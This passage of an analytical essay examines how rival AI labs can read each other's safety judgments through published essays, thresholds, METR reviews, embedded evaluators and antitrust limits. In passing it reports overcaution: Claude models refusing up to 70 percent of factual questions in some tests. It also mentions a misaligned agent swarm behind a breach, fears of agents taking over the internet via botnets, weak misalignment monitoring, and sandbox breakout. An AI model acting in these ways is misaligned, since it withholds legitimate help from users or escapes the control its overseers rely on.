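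A rival can learn most from the signatories' claim that every company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Suppose each lab in the four-lab example has a 75 percent accurate test, but the pressure leads a lab with a "dangerous" result to release anyway 80 percent of the time. A lab is still three times as likely to hold back if release is dangerous as if it is safe, because only labs with a "dangerous" result hold back. But a release now multiplies the odds of danger by 0.89, compared with 0.33 without the pressure. If the signatories are right, a rival should take very little comfort from seeing other labs go ahead.

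### What Amodei and Pachocki have written

In September, Amodei gave rivals more evidence of his risk judgment by explaining what had changed his mind. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. His other reason was the Hugging Face breach. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. Less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and he thought every lab should act as if the breach had been its own.

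A rival can check these claims by searching its own logs for similar incidents and seeing whether its own research has sped up. But Amodei described what a misaligned swarm might be able to do, not how likely a lab was to produce one, so the rival can't work out a probability from the essay.

In November, Amodei (2026) came a little closer to giving an estimate of the risk. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the right choices could make the risks "very small", and that Anthropic would stop if it ever ceased to believe that safe development was possible. Taken literally, this means that as long as Anthropic continues, its leaders think AI can be safe, though it leaves open under what conditions. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks Amodei is implying that a slowdown within the United States would probably be enough, but admits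 that Amodei never says so. Lifland expects that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and an agreement with China. So even a specialist who had read Amodei's long essay on the subject had to guess at his estimate.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects more harshly that Amodei "has to take this position" because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. If so, Amodei would have written much the same thing whatever he privately believed, and a rival should hardly change its estimate. The objection applies less to the September essay, because Amodei could have defended his strategy without saying that Anthropic's own models had caused incidents.

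At OpenAI, the clearest warning came from Pachocki. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September 2026, he called for "extreme caution" and wrote that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed" (quoted in Pedro, 2026). Internal results led him to expect recursive self-improvement within a few years, according to Mowshowitz's summary, also titled *An Alien Mind* (2026). Rivals could not have learned of those results from OpenAI's products. But "as needed" lets OpenAI alone decide how much danger would make it stop. And on the day the essay appeared, the company reported that its AI agents were doing 3.1 days of work for every day of human work (Constantin, *An OpenAI slowdown, argued by the man running research*, 2026).

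### Why a competitor might exaggerate

A lab that persuades its rivals to slow down gains time on them, so it might warn of danger even if it saw little. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, publicly doubted the sincerity of AI companies that wanted both more safety regulation and exemptions from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request for an exemption a ruse.

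In *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'*, O'Callahan (2026), who signed the letter, replied to suspicions of this kind. He believes that everyone he knows who signed is sincere, and suspects that critics look for hidden motives partly because the alternative is disturbing. He can judge his acquaintances better than an outsider can, but sincere employees can work for a company that has other reasons to endorse their letter. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the letter's language. A rival therefore shouldn't count the company's endorsement and its employees' signatures as separate evidence.

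Executives also adjust their words to the audience. On 12 September, Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed with Amodei's call for a slower pace (Isaac, 2026, *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development*). Seventeen days later, six AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A rival that knew only about the accord would have thought the industry was fairly relaxed about risk.

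Newton (2026) argues in *The AI warnings are coming from inside the lab* that labs are "lousy messengers" on safety, but that it would be foolish to ignore them. A rival can follow that advice by giving most weight to what it can check and to promises that require the speaker to give something up. Amodei's essay included one such promise, to admit outside evaluators whether or not other labs did. The call for everybody to slow down required Anthropic to give up much less.

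### Thresholds announced in advance

In November, Pachocki proposed something more definite than "as needed", asking developers to commit to common limits "based on perplexity and other measurements" and not cross them until they could better understand and monitor AI. The quoted wording comes from Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and lower is better. A model that on average gives the correct next piece a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8.

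Pachocki named four weaknesses. The measure is hard to compare across labs, it is remote from tests of what a model can do, it misses progress made after pretraining, and its lowest possible value is unknown. The first weakness matters most to a rival trying to interpret another lab's restraint. Labs split text into pieces of different lengths. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well overall, but one lab splits it into 250 pieces and the other into 200. If the first lab's perplexity is 8, the second's is about 13. Measuring per character would remove this problem, but the labs would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on. Larsen and colleagues add that a lab could game the measure. They think a perplexity limit would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing down.

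Safety frameworks already contain capability thresholds. If a lab publishes a threshold and later pauses because a model has crossed it, rivals learn roughly what its test showed. In the earlier example, each rival had a 60 percent chance of holding back for reasons unrelated to danger, so its restraint had a likelihood ratio of only 1.29. If using the threshold as an excuse required faking a test result, that chance might fall to 5 percent. The ratio would then rise to 2.65, and the fourth lab's estimate of danger after three such pauses would rise from 41 to 86 percent.

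Rivals can rely on a lab's published threshold only if the lab applies it promptly and honestly. OpenAI pledged to pause development at its "Critical" level until it could build better controls. According to Nolan, several outside experts believed in July that the Hugging Face breach might already have crossed that threshold, but OpenAI did not confirm it. Its August announcement was about a different model, Astra. Rivals could read the threshold, but they had to wait for OpenAI to say whether a model had crossed it.

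### When each lab's restraint depends on the others

The frameworks also contain exceptions based on what rivals do. GovAI found that six labs took competitors' risks into account, and OpenAI's clause is unusually detailed. Under the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, announce the change publicly, and keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions may change when OpenAI finishes rewriting the framework.

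Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its equivalent of OpenAI's framework, makes a pause itself depend on Anthropic's position in the race. When Anthropic dropped its old promise in February 2026, TIME reported that the new policy provides for a delay if the company's leaders think both that Anthropic is ahead and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. This makes it hard to infer Anthropic's view of the risk from a decision to continue. Suppose a rival thinks each condition has a 50 percent chance of being met, independently of the other. If Anthropic always delayed when it saw a significant risk, its failure to delay would show that it saw none. Under the two-part rule, if Anthropic doesn't delay, there is still a 33 percent chance that it sees a significant risk but doesn't think it is ahead.

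Exceptions like OpenAI's can also make one lab's judgment look like several. Suppose one lab's test comes out "safe" and it releases a model with weak safeguards. A second lab then weakens its own safeguards to compete, whatever its test showed. A third lab that started at even odds and counted two "safe" results would estimate a 10 percent chance that such a release is dangerous. The right figure is 25 percent, because only the first lab's release reflects a test result.

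In the worst case, two frightened labs both continue because each expects the other to. Suppose each would be better off by 5 if both paused than if both continued. A lab that paused alone would be worse off by 2, because it would lose ground without making the world much safer. If each lab expects to gain nothing extra by continuing while the other pauses, it should pause when it thinks the other has more than a 2 in 7 (about 29 percent) chance of pausing. If both put that chance at 20 percent, both continue. Each then sees the other continue and becomes more confident that it was right not to pause.

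The former Microsoft executive Steven Sinofsky dismissed the July letter, saying that the companies "could just stop". In this example, stopping alone would be a bad choice for either lab, but both could stop if each knew the other's judgment. Axios described the labs' situation as a prisoner's dilemma. In a true prisoner's dilemma, a lab does better by continuing even when it knows that its rival will pause, so learning the rival's judgment wouldn't help unless someone could enforce an agreement. Which description fits depends on how much a lab would gain by pulling ahead of a paused rival. Anthropic kept training during OpenAI's pause in August, as it would have in a prisoner's dilemma, but it also said that its safeguards were good enough.

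### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Outside inspectors can check a lab's judgment without relying on its public statements. On 20 October 2026, METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities rather than safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

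For a rival, METR's reason matters as much as its verdict. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to have harmful aims, to be capable enough to act on them, and to get past the safeguards. Two labs could then both report a risk of 0.2 percent on quite different grounds:

| Why the risk is low | Harmful aims | Capable enough | Gets past safeguards | Risk | Risk if a 50% chance of being capable enough |
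|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model is too weak | 20% | 2% | 50% | 0.2% | 5% |
| Good training and safeguards | 2% | 50% | 20% | 0.2% | 0.2% |

A rival with similar methods and a stronger model could safely rely on the second lab's verdict but not the first's. METR gave Anthropic the first kind of verdict, which also goes out of date as soon as the same lab builds a stronger model. METR judged Anthropic's position in July, and by the time it published, Anthropic had been selling Fable 5.1 for weeks.

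The withheld examples lowered METR's opinion of the monitoring, so a rival who saw only the public version would have thought too well of it. The rival could learn from METR that its view was too favorable, but not by how much.

### Evaluators inside the labs

In his September essay, Amodei proposed that every frontier lab give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. The evaluators would report incidents, check whether the lab was keeping its commitments, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff this kind of access. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

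OpenAI followed in mid-November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask for delays, according to its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. A delay of even a few weeks could make a finding too late for a rival deciding whether to release a model.

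METR now works inside both companies. It presumably can't tell one lab what it has seen at the other, but it can apply the same standard to both and publish the results, which neither lab can do itself. A rival could then compare the two risk assessments without working out how strictly each lab judges its own models.

In the summer of 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI also ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some of the usual safeguards switched off, and published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved about as well as Anthropic's Claude models or better, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that the Claude models refused to answer up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy, apparently to avoid giving wrong answers.

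Each lab learned how the other's models behaved under tests it understood and trusted, which is better evidence than the other's decision to release them. But all of these models were already on the market, so neither lab could learn of a danger before release. Nor did either lab have to say how dangerous it thought its own models were. Repeating the exercise with unreleased models would solve the timing problem, if the labs were willing to let a competitor use them.

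### What competition law and secrecy prevent

US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they sell, and a joint slowdown could look like such an agreement. Amodei wrote in September that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. By 20 September, four subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini had filed a proposed class action accusing the companies of agreeing to slow AI development, according to Slashdot's *Lawsuit Says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI And Google Made Illegal Agreement* (2026). Earlier that month, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws had urged the labs to agree to a slowdown, calling for a "Mutually Agreed Pacing" framework to be set up immediately in a letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026).

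The companies asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", according to the headline of Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. The companies may not need an exemption for everything. Contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) debated whether existing law already distinguishes genuine, narrowly tailored safety cooperation from a cartel, and Hanley and Rao think safety talks can go ahead without an exemption.

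The legal risk probably depends on what the labs tell each other. A safety finding, such as "Our test found that this kind of model can break out of its sandbox," is easier to defend than a conditional promise, such as "We will hold ours back if you hold back yours," which is close to an agreement not to compete. A lab that fears it is the lone optimist mainly needs other labs' findings. The two frightened labs, each continuing because the other is, need conditional promises. Sharing findings still carries some legal risk, because courts can treat an exchange of sensitive information as evidence of a hidden agreement.

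Even where the law allows labs to share their risk estimates, the need for secrecy is an obstacle. A lab that tells a rival it sees a 15 percent chance of disaster from its next model also reveals that the model exists and is nearly ready. If it explains the figure, it may give away a method of attack or a research result.

An evaluator trusted by several labs could partly solve this problem by asking each lab's leaders the same question about the same kind of model and publishing only the median answer and the range. The fifth lab would then know whether the others thought release would be slightly bad or disastrous, without learning anyone's plans. With so few labs, a rival might still guess who gave which answer, and a lab that wanted its competitors to slow down could exaggerate in private as easily as in public. An evaluator working inside the lab could at least compare the answer with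 the lab's own test results. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has announced such an arrangement.
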